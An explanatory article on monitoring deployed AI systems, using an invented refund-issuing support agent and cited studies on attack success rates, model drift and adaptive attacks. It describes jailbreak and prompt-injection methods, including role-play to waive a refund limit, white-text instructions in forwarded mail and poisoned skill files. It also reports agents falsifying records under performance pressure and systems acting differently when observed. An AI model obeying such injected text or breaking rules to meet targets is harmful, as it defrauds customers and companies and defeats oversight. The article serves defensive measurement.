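# Monitoring safety and quality metrics in deployed AI systems

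## What is measured after an AI system goes live

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring how it behaves for as long as it is in use. Safety metrics describe how often the system does something harmful or forbidden, especially when someone is trying to make it do so. Quality metrics describe how well it does its job. Most companies that build products on large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) run some tests before release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives two reasons to keep measuring after release. Tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which leave out the variety of real use. A language model can also respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so one good answer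 does not guarantee another.

### The parts of a production system

A model is only one part of what a customer uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a program that processes inputs to perform tasks, and a system as one or more models combined with other components for practical use. A production AI system is a system in real use, made up of the model and its instructions, tools, data sources and safeguards.

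A hypothetical mail-order company sells household goods and runs a customer-support agent that reads incoming email and can issue refunds. (An agent is a system in which a model uses tools to work through a task in several steps.) The company rents its model from a large AI developer and has never trained one, which is common. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in production or pilot use. They found that 70% relied on off-the-shelf models steered by written instructions, with no retraining. They found respondents largely through their own professional networks, so the percentage is a rough guide.

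Suppose a customer emails a company to say that a lamp arrived broken. The company's software adds the email to a system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions, such as to refund damaged goods within 30 days and never reveal another customer's details, and sends the whole text to the model. The model outputs a request to look up the order. Ordinary software performs the lookup, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. The model then outputs a request for a €40 refund, and the loop continues until it produces a reply to the customer. On each pass, the model receives the company's rules, the customer's words and any database records as one continuous text.

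This loop is surrounded by safeguards, which are protections outside the model's training, such as filters, permission limits and confirmation steps. In the invented company, the refund tool blocks any payment above €100 until an employee confirms it, whatever the model's output.

A fault in one part of an AI system can show up in another. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) divides such systems into five layers: data preparation, the model, the agent's steps and tool use, the underlying computers and networks, and the business process that uses the output. If the order database falls a day behind, the support agent will start turning down valid refund requests even though the model hasn't changed, and a team that monitors only the model would look for the fault in the wrong place.

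### Attacks and how to count them

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it can be made to misbehave, and a red-team run is one such campaign. The invented company's red team writes to the company's support agent under false names and tries to get refunds it isn't owed.

Two kinds of attack are very common. A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to do what its rules forbid. For example, a customer tells the support agent to play a manager who may ignore the 30-day refund limit, and the agent issues the refund. A prompt injection uses instructions hidden in content that the system reads. For example, a fraudster puts white text on a white background in a fake delivery notice. When an unsuspecting customer, who may well be the victim, forwards the notice to support, the agent reads a command to send the refund to the fraudster's account.

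NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, calls this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from attacks in which the user supplies the overriding instructions. The weakness arises because instructions and data reach a language model in the single stretch of text described above, so anyone who controls some of the data can try to get the model to treat it as instructions. NIST compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack that hides database commands in what should be plain data. Because defences inside the model remain unreliable, NIST also describes designing the rest of the system on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output if attackers can reach it. The €100 limit follows that reasoning by capping the loss from any single payment, even when an attack on the model fully succeeds.

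Each month the hypothetical red team pursues 120 goals. A goal is what the attacker wants, such as an unauthorised refund or another customer's home address. The team makes 10 attempts at each goal because the agent's responses vary and a real attacker can also try again. A judge (a person, a program or another model) decides whether each of the 1,200 attempts succeeded.

The usual summary of such a run is the attack success rate (ASR). Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, define it as the share of all attack inputs that produce a response the system should not have given. If 36 of the 1,200 invented attempts succeed, the ASR is 3%. Counted by goals instead of attempts, the same 36 successes could give a rate anywhere from 3% to 30%, depending on how many goals they are spread across. Srivastava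 et al. add that the ASR describes only the session that produced it, and that a repeat may not reproduce it. They also warn against comparing different applications on ASR alone, since a banking chatbot needs attacks about banking and a score from unrelated attacks can mislead.

In a red-team run, the team knows how many attacks it sent, but it does not know how many arrive in real traffic. Suppose the agent answers 40,000 real emails in the same month, and the company's accountants trace four bad refunds to hidden instructions (both figures are also invented). The team cannot calculate what share of attacks succeeded, because most failed attacks look like odd emails and some successful ones may have gone unnoticed. If the accountants find eight bad refunds the following month, attackers may have become busier, the agent may have become weaker, or the accountants may have become better at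 looking. Dividing four by 40,000 gives the share of all emails that led to a traced bad refund, which is useful for estimating losses but nearly useless for judging how well the agent resists attacks.

Real traffic reveals the attacks that outsiders actually attempt, including ones the red team never thought of. A company therefore needs data from both real traffic and planned red-team runs, and should keep the two sets of numbers separate. An attack success rate (ASR) from 1,200 planned attempts measures how well the agent resisted those attacks, not how often customers will suffer a successful one.

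### Quality metrics

For the support agent, task completion is the share of requests that it finishes. Accuracy is the share of its answers and refund decisions that are correct under the company's policy. A wrongful refusal occurs when the system declines or blocks a legitimate request, such as when the mail filter rejects a valid claim for the broken lamp as suspicious. Delay is the time from the customer's email to the reply, and cost is what the company pays for each case, mostly in fees for the model. Safety metrics mean little without these measures, because an agent that refused every refund would let no fraudulent one through but would also deny every valid claim.

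Software teams measured delay and cost long before they ran language models. Slow or failing services lose customers, computing bills arrive every month, and software can record delay and cost automatically. According to Naveed and colleagues, traditional metrics also include availability, the volume of work handled, computing resource use and error rate. Rao and colleagues trace the practice through DevOps, which had taken shape by 2008 and builds automated testing and monitoring into software development, and then through MLOps, its counterpart for machine learning.

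These older measures miss much of what goes wrong in an AI product. A system can stay online and return valid responses while its accuracy or safety gets worse, without any error message. When the support agent sends a prompt, polite and mistaken refusal, every traditional metric still looks normal. Naveed and colleagues point out that checking only the final reply can also hide problems, because an agent may loop, call unnecessary tools, leave a task half done, or reach a correct answer through an unsafe action. Monitoring therefore has to record an agent's steps as well as the outcome.

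How much each metric matters depends on the product. Response time, for example, matters less for an email agent working in the background than for a voice agent. Among the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond, mostly because they did background work that people would have done more slowly.

Accuracy and task completion are harder to track than delay because somebody has to decide what a correct answer would have been. Pan and colleagues found that 74% of deployed agents depended mainly on human evaluation, and that 75% of teams worked without formal benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks with a fixed way of scoring). *AlphaEval* (2026) includes a survey of 27 AI product companies. About a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria, 70% left testing to developers as a side task, and 63% had low confidence that model updates improved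 their products. The sample is small, but the last figure describes a basic failure of monitoring, since these companies cannot tell whether a change made their product better.

### How settled the methods are

NIST AI 800-4, a survey published in March 2026, is the broadest attempt so far to find out what practitioners monitor and what difficulties they face. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025: one for federal specialists (33 attendees), one for outside experts (26) and one with the NIST AI Consortium (157). Rao and colleagues put the total at over 250, although those figures add up to 216. They also reviewed 87 papers that described real cases of monitoring or advanced monitoring methods. Two reviewers sorted the attendees' statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers by the same themes.

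Six categories of monitoring came out of this. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the invented support agent.

| Category | NIST's question | For the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Task completion, correct refund decisions, wrongful refusals |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Delay, outages, cost per email |
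| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Customers' ratings, and whether they understand the replies |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | ASR in the monthly run, hidden instructions in real mail |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Handling of personal data |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of customers fare worse across many cases |

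Red teaming belongs under security, most of the quality metrics under functionality, and delay and cost under operational monitoring. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that these categories overlap. For instance, they place the quality of outputs under human factors, so a wrong answer that also annoys a customer could count under both functionality and human factors. Similarly, a flood of malicious emails that slows the agent down is a security problem, but the company may first notice it as a delay.

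The main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even shared terms for this work are still at an early stage. Attendees lacked standards to monitor against, and one said that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." In functionality monitoring, people seemed fairly sure what they wanted to measure but much less sure how to measure it. They had trouble setting a baseline and deciding how large a departure from it should trigger action. They often lacked a trustworthy set of correct answers to compare outputs with, and they struggled to detect falling performance and data drift, a change between the data from before a system's release and the data it receives afterward.

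Rao and colleagues list only one barrier specific to security monitoring, which is that deceptive behaviour is hard to detect because a system may act differently when observed. They group other unsolved security problems, such as the lack of agreed ways to report incidents and flaws, with the problems common to all six categories. Security took up a larger share of the papers than of the workshop discussion.

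The survey reports what practitioners and researchers said and did not test any monitoring method. Its literature search ended in June 2025, which is a long time ago in this field. A more recent review by Naveed and colleagues, dated November 2026, covers 94 sources on monitoring machine-learning systems in production. Of these, 57 came from outside the academic literature, mostly from the websites of monitoring tools. Among the 78 sources that presented an approach or a tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation of it, 24 reported tests on stored data or under controlled conditions, and only nine evaluated monitoring in a live production system. No source covered all five layers.

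The evidence is weakest for products like the support agent. Naveed and colleagues found that all the coverage of how well agents carry out their tasks, and most of the coverage of safety, came from non-academic sources, where claims without an evaluation were most common. A monitoring tool may work well without a published test, but a company that buys one for its email agent will usually have to test for itself whether the tool detects when the agent gets worse, for example by feeding it known failures.

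## Why a clean red-team result goes out of date

Suppose the mail-order company's red team makes 1,200 attempts at refund fraud in its March run and none succeeds. This shows only that these attacks, made with this much effort, failed against this version of the support agent on these dates. The agent could still be vulnerable to refund fraud, since all 1,200 attempts could fail by chance if the true success rate is low. From April onward, the model, the software around it and the attackers may also be different.

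That description should include effort because more effort alone can turn a failed attack into a successful one. In January 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which reports tests of agent hijacking, CAISI's name for prompt injection against agents. Across five malicious tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt each and 80% with 25 attempts each. A run with one attempt per goal, instead of the 10 the invented company makes, would have missed that rise.

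### The model changes

Developers release new models every few months, and a company that rents one will usually move to its successor eventually. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested whether newer models are at least as hard to attack as the ones they replace. It covered three Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1.

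The study started from 7,826 harmful intents, short statements of something harmful that an attacker might want, in ten categories such as cybersecurity, economic crime and child safety. An attacker model with its refusals removed turned each intent into jailbreaks. Two families of attack ran at full scale against all three models. In tree search, the attacker model writes several versions of a request, drops the unpromising ones and develops the rest over up to three rounds. In one-shot persuasion, it rewrites the request once to be more persuasive, without feedback. Each model was attacked 15,652 times, counting each tree search as one attempt. A scoring model flagged the apparent successes, and five judge models from five different developers then assessed each one. Franco counted a success only if at least four of the five judged the reply harmful.

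| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, both attack families | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Success, tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Success, one-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that drew any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

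Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded three times as often as attacks on Fable 5, the model it replaced. A company that had tested Fable 5, found little and assumed the same was true of Fable 5.1 would have been badly wrong, particularly about persuasion.

Some of the gap may come from the attacker, though. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models, using a newer attacker model (Qwen3.8-27B instead of Qwen3-32B) and a different model to steer the tree search. A better attacker would make Fable 5.1 look weaker than it is. Franco argues that a better attacker should raise success rates more or less evenly, but persuasion rose far more than tree search, and tree search's success rate in the child-safety category fell from 10.17% to 5.49%. The argument has some force, but one-shot persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes, so a better writer might well gain most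 there. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would show how much the attacker matters, but nobody has done that. Franco stands by the direction of the change but treats its size as uncertain.

The lower rows of the table make it harder to call one model "more robust" than another. Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of the attempts, and an empty reply can't be harmful. When it did reply, tree search broke it about as often as it broke Opus 4.8. The three models also failed on different subjects. Cybersecurity attacks succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8 and about 1% or less against the other two, while requests for help with psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1. An overall rate can therefore improve while the rate for one kind of harm gets worse. The tests left out any company's own instructions and filters, so none of these numbers predicts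 how a support agent would do.

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, avoided the problem of a changed attacker by sending identical prompts to both generations of each model. Twenty-six professional red teamers wrote 726 prompts, half of them with images, and human raters scored how harmful the replies were. The attack success rate rose from 19% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5, and from 9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It fell from 62% to 55% between two of Mistral's Pixtral models and from 39% to 34% between two of Alibaba's Qwen models. These figures are rough because the group of raters changed between rounds and the paper's text and summary table give different results for the older models, although GPT and Claude get worse on either set of figures.

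Agents can also become less safe from one model version to the next when nobody is attacking them. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) put agents under pressure to hit a performance target that they could reach only by breaking a rule, for example by falsifying patient records. They ran the same 40 scenarios on old and new models from nine product families. The share of runs with a serious violation rose in four families and fell in five. Only two of those changes were clearly larger than chance, and both were increases: from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20.

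A team that only replays its old attacks may miss a decline in safety. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested four generations of Google's open Gemma models using an evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the most successful attacks. Among the attacks that the search kept for each generation, 21.3% produced a harmful reply from Gemma 1, 19.0% from Gemma 2, 33.7% from Gemma 3 and 12.3% from Gemma 4. But when Mitra tested Gemma 3 with attacks developed against the other generations, only 4.5% to 6.7% worked. The ranking of the four models is only suggestive, because the study ran three searches per model and used a small judge model whose "harmful" verdicts were confirmed by a larger model 74% of the time.

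All of these comparisons involve a new model with a new name, but a provider can also change what it serves under an existing name. A well-known 2023 study compared versions of ChatGPT that were openly different. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for unannounced changes. A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones. The team sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, every hour for more than four months, and tracked those probabilities for the first token of the reply. They flagged a change when the probabilities moved far outside their normal variation.

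They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, a little under one per endpoint per year. All but three affected models with openly published weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The method can't distinguish a retrained model from new server software. No provider confirmed the details, although one replied that it makes changes regularly. Many of these changes probably had no effect on safety, but a customer can't tell which ones did without testing again.

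Fixing the model version helps, up to a point. Providers offer both snapshots, which are dated versions meant to stay the same, and aliases, which are general names that point to whichever version is current. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes how the alias "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. A test report that gave only that alias would not identify which release the team had tested. But even with a dated name, the team has to trust the provider not to have changed the model. Of the nine model developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, seven published safety measurements, and none gave outsiders a way to check that the model now answering requests is the one in the published evaluation. A provider may also reroute some requests to a fallback model, so responses under a single name may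 come from two different models.

### The surroundings change

The invented company could change what its agent can do without changing the model. In April it might let the agent change delivery addresses as well as issue refunds. A fraudster could then have a replacement lamp sent to his own address. The March red-team run would include no attempts at this, because the agent couldn't change addresses then.

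The system prompt is the easiest part of a deployed system to edit, and often has the fewest checks on who edits it. Chauvin and colleagues recount three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Two were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. Ordinary differences in wording may matter too. In two scenarios written by Li and colleagues, agents do nearly the same job, checking experimental data against statistical thresholds and reporting the outcome. Agents committed a serious violation in 4.5% of runs when preparing a grant renewal and in 66.7% when preparing a journal submission. The scenarios differ in more than wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, but it gives reason to doubt that a test result will still hold after the prompt is rewritten.

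A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may carry it out when it has tools. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that harmful requests to GPT-4o, now an old model, succeeded 12% of the time in a chat window and 74% of the time when the model controlled a web browser. Neither case involved a special attack. A clean result for a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that an agent a company later builds from it is safe.

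**Data sources.** Many agents now load skill files, text documents that explain how to do a particular job, and companies often take them from other people. *Poisoned Skills* (2026) tested the effect of planting instructions in one such file. Without the file, seven models complied with harmful requests 0.5% of the time on average. With it, the rate ranged from 13.7% to 68.9% across the same seven models, which had not been changed. For the support agent, the equivalent would be a returns guide copied from a supplier's website.

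The same model can come with different safeguards depending on where a company rents it. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, and Abraham and Bucknall note that OpenAI's own service does not have that filter. A company that tests on Azure and later moves to OpenAI to save money loses that filter, possibly without anyone deciding to remove it.

**Fine-tuning.** A customer may also decide to fine-tune the model, which changes its weights by training it further on the customer's own examples. Even harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, a finding that *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) credits to Qi and colleagues (2023) and He and colleagues (2024). The paper studies when training models to answer harmless requests they used to refuse also makes them answer harmful ones. A support team might try this kind of training to fix wrongful refusals,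 and would have every reason to think it was only improving quality.

How much fine-tuning weakens refusals depends on the training examples. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports experiments on seven chat models using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Training on Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions with answers, weakened refusals in all 21 runs, typically raising the share of harmful requests that the model answered by 22 percentage points. Two similar collections weakened refusals in 18 and 15 runs out of 21. Examples of a single narrow task mostly did no damage, though school mathematics problems weakened one model's refusals by 23 to 35 points.

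A few thousand old support emails could behave more like general instructions or more like a narrow task, so the company would have to test. It would also have to test after every retraining, even on the same emails, because training runs that differed only in their random starting point ended up as much as 26 points apart.

### The attackers change

A company can log its own changes and keep some record of its provider's, but nobody tells it when an attacker thinks of a new attack. A new attack alone can make an unchanged agent start to fail.

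CAISI's hijacking tests measured how much difference new attacks make. They used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which an agent handles ordinary tasks and comes across malicious instructions in emails, files or messages. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the best models at resisting such attacks and much better than the previous version. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for this model, using a random subset of the tasks in one simulated workplace. On held-back tasks from the same workplace, their best attack succeeded 81% of the time.

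The held-back tasks rule out the possibility that the team had merely found a trick for a few specific cases. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces, which suggests that a real attacker would not need to know much about the target company. Before this exercise, a tester could have honestly reported that the new model was a large improvement, but that was true only for the old attacks.

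Defences added around a model have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They argued that the original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or automated attacks not designed for the defence being tested. They adapted their attacks to each defence, using a program that proposed attacks, scored how close each one came to working, and used the best to write the next batch. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

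The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the 12 defences. It rose from as low as 1% to above 95% for two defences that rely on carefully arranged instructions, and from 2% to 96% for a model that its developers had trained to ignore injected commands. Of four filters that screen text for attacks, three let more than 90% of them through and the fourth let through 71%. One defence depended on a check that attackers were not supposed to know about. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with it.

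Unlike a refund fraudster, these attackers had plenty of computing power and, when attacking a filter, could see its confidence score after every try. The results therefore show that the defences can be broken, but not how often ordinary criminals would break them. The human competitors' results partly address this limitation, because they had only limited feedback. In the subset of cases where Nasr and colleagues compared them with the automated search, the humans collectively succeeded every time and the search succeeded 69% of the time.

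Models have improved a great deal since those experiments, but adapted attacks still succeed far more often than old ones. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, each with an instruction hidden on the page. The original instructions succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. The testers then allowed up to 64 attempts per task, revising the instruction in response to what the agent did. Success rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, to 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and to between 78.81% and 95.41% against the other five. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate before adaptation, at 0.49%, so a customer comparing agents on the fixed attacks would have chosen it over Claude Sonnet 5, which resisted the adapted attacks better.

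A refund is an action that changes something in an application. Adapted attacks with that kind of goal succeeded less often than those meant only to alter the agent's answer, at 7.90% against Sonnet 5 and 28.52% against GPT-5.5. Those rates are still far too high for an agent that handles money without other safeguards.

Adapting an attack used to take an expert, but increasingly a program can do it. The attacker models in Franco's study were openly available, ran on the institute's own machines and worked without human help. Most of the successful tree searches against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 succeeded in the first round. The change of attacker that makes those two models harder to compare is a small example of how improving attackers make a result go out of date. Franco switched because, within months, the original attacker was no longer the strongest available.

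### What an old result is still worth

Last quarter's clean run still has some value, because some kinds of attack have nearly stopped working against the best models. Franco also tried fixed templates, which disguise a harmful request in a standard way, such as a code or a stock role-play, and do not change in response to the model's reply. Out of 46,956 attempts against each model, 80 succeeded against Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 against Fable 5 (0.04%). Franco did not run this test on Fable 5.1. CAISI also describes leading models as increasingly robust to known fixed attacks.

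A clean run against known attacks is still useful to a shop. Many people who try to cheat a support agent will paste in something they found online and give up when it fails, and the clean run is good evidence about how the agent will handle them. Nasr and colleagues similarly think filters are worth using against unsophisticated attackers, even though they broke every filter they tried. But some fixed attacks keep working on newer models. The 726 prompts that Ford and colleagues reused still drew harmful replies from GPT-5 about a quarter of the time. Skilled people had written each of those prompts individually, and such prompts seem to stay effective longer than templates.

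*The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that patterns of refusal and compliance differ more between model families than within them, and concluded that a test of one version represents its relatives reasonably well. Across several generations of Meta's Llama models, for instance, harmful output stayed below 0.12% on a standard collection of statements about social groups. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the jumps in the GPT, Grok and Gemma results, unless ordinary behaviour is more stable than behaviour under attack. The test methods suggest that it is, since an adaptive attacker searches for a model's weak points, while a fixed collection of statements tests the same things each time. An old result is probably a fair guide to how often a successor will refuse ordinary requests, but a poor guide to how well it will resist a determined attacker.

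Old attacks are still somewhat useful for testing new models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and succeeded at least once against every model. In later tests, attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. A team that switches to a cheaper, weaker model should therefore expect its old successful attacks to be informative. It learns much less if it switches to a stronger model and they all fail.

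How long the hypothetical company's March result stays useful also depends on what the company recorded. To repeat the run in June and see whether the same attacks still fail, it needs the attacks, the number of attempts, the dated model name, the system prompt, the list of tools and the filter settings. If it kept only "0 out of 1,200", it can't meaningfully compare the June result with the March one.

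If the red team also confirmed in March that the €100 refund limit works, that finding may outlast all the others. A new model or a more cleverly written email can't invalidate it. The limit holds until somebody edits the refund tool or an attacker learns to fool the employee who confirms larger payments.

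## Choosing the safety metric and the quality metrics beside it

Suppose a later monthly run against the invented support agent ends with 14 successes in 1,200 attempts, an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.2% per attempt. The rate per goal is 5% if the successes fell on 6 of the 120 goals and 11.7% if they fell on 14. A customer who hears only that "our attack success rate is 1.2%" can't tell whether the company counted attempts or goals.

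### Attempts, goals and repeated tries

ASR at k attempts is the share of goals that an attacker reaches at least once when allowed k attempts at each.

Suppose every attempt at a goal has the same chance p of success, whatever happened on earlier attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

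1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, this comes to 9.6% for 10 attempts and 63% for 100.

The right k depends on the attacker. Someone who sends the same poisoned email to thousands of shops gets about one try at each, so the rate per attempt better indicates what a single shop should expect. A fraudster who keeps opening new accounts can keep trying until the company notices him, so the rate at 10 or 100 attempts is more relevant. Locking an account after three rejected refund claims can therefore reduce a persistent attacker's success without changing the model.

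One run can give the ASR for several numbers of attempts, k. If c of the 10 attempts at a goal succeeded, the chance that k attempts picked at random from those 10 include a success is 1 − C(10 − c, k) / C(10, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A goal with two successes in 10 attempts counts as 0.2 for k = 1, 0.53 for k = 3 and 1 for k = 10. Averaging the k = 3 values over all 120 goals gives the ASR at three attempts without any new attacks. The calculation doesn't suit an attacker who learns from each failure, because it ignores the order of the attempts.

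Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparisons of ASRs often fail to support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They also think the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because it suggests a share of attacks, whereas jailbreak studies report a share of goals, with varying rules for when a goal counts as reached. Srivastava and colleagues, quoted earlier, define the ASR as a share of attack inputs, so published definitions use different denominators.

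Their main example is a comparison by Huang and colleagues of two ways to jailbreak Llama 2 13B Chat, an old open model from Meta. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, gets the model to comply. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation.

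The GCG test ran the search for 500 steps and then took one reply per request. The Generation Exploitation test collected eight replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the request counted as a success if the judge accepted that reply. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies. The two methods' success rates therefore can't show which method is better, since one describes a single try and the other the best of 392. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries as well, using the strings from its successive search steps.

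Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how often repetition alone succeeds. A large study by Chu and colleagues had given 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries at each of 160 harmful requests. Chouldechova's team sent the same requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, without any jailbreak, at a setting that made the replies very random. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best jailbreak had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the comparison is only approximate, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent effectiveness may have come from repeated tries.

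A team can compare two rates only if it knows that both estimate the same quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues would have the team specify what counts as success, which goals the tests represent, what the attacker can do, and how to combine the results of separate attempts at a goal into one result. A successful attack on the support agent might be one that causes an unauthorised payment or disclosure. The attacker might be able to send email but not read the system prompt, and one success in 10 attempts might count as reaching the goal. If the company changes any of this between April and May, it can't attribute the difference between the two months' rates to a change in the agent.

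The test requests also have to ask for something genuinely harmful. Chu and colleagues intended all 160 of their requests to break providers' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten requests about political activities had an answer that would clearly break OpenAI's policy. A judge that makes more mistakes on one system than on another can also make two equally safe systems score differently.

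### Why the simple formula overshoots

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports three measurements that test the formula. They come from a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks by the security company Gray Swan, run on Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

| Attempts | Formula, with p = 4.7% | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
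| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula predicts the ASR fairly well at 10 attempts but badly at 100, most likely because some goals are much harder to reach than others. Suppose that 37% of the goals can't be reached at all and that each attempt at the other 63% succeeds 7.5% of the time. The average is still 4.7% per attempt, but the ASR is now 34% at 10 attempts and 63% at 100, almost exactly what Gray Swan measured. Many other mixtures would fit these three numbers equally well, so this doesn't show that 37% of the goals were unreachable.

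If attempts are independent but some goals are easier than others, the ASR at several attempts is always below the formula's prediction. Extra attempts at an easy goal add little because the attacker has probably reached it already, and extra attempts at a very hard goal mostly fail. CAISI's hijacking tests fit this pattern. The average success rate was 57% at one attempt, which would imply almost 100% at 25 attempts if every task were equally hard, but CAISI measured 80%.

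Chouldechova and colleagues found that the spread of difficulty across requests can matter even when the average stays the same. They sampled 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests under each of the 49 settings. With one reply per request, the success rate stayed near 20% under all but the most random settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 replies rose as the settings became more random. Greater randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, and 49 tries were often enough for such a request to succeed at least once.

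So a company that wants to know what an attacker can achieve in 100 attempts has to make 100 attempts per goal, at least for a sample of its goals. The formula still gives a useful comparison. For the invented run, 1.2% per attempt would mean about 13 goals reached out of 120 if all were equally hard. If the red team reached only 6, the agent probably has a few specific weaknesses, such as one trick with forwarded delivery notices that works repeatedly. If it reached 14, the agent seems to fail occasionally against almost any attack, which is harder to fix.

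### Injection rates that developers publish

A company can look up some attack success rates (ASRs) before it rents a model. Gray Swan's current benchmark, built with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers, contains 1,804 prompt injections across 37 scenarios. Gray Swan took the injections from public red-teaming competitions and chose ones that transferred well from one model to another. They are designed to cause serious harm, such as stealing private data or making an unintended payment.

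Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the technical report that accompanied the model in September, gives these results:

| Model | ASR at 1 attempt | ASR at 10 | ASR at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an ASR of 9.2% at 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Gray Swan tested Anthropic's models without their special protections against injection, while other developers' public services may have included such protections. But missing protections would make Anthropic's models look worse, so they can't explain the lead.

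The ASR also depends on what the agent is doing. At 15 attempts, injections succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it called tools. The support agent calls tools, so the 0.0% figure is the closest match, though it covers only attacks that Gray Swan had already collected.

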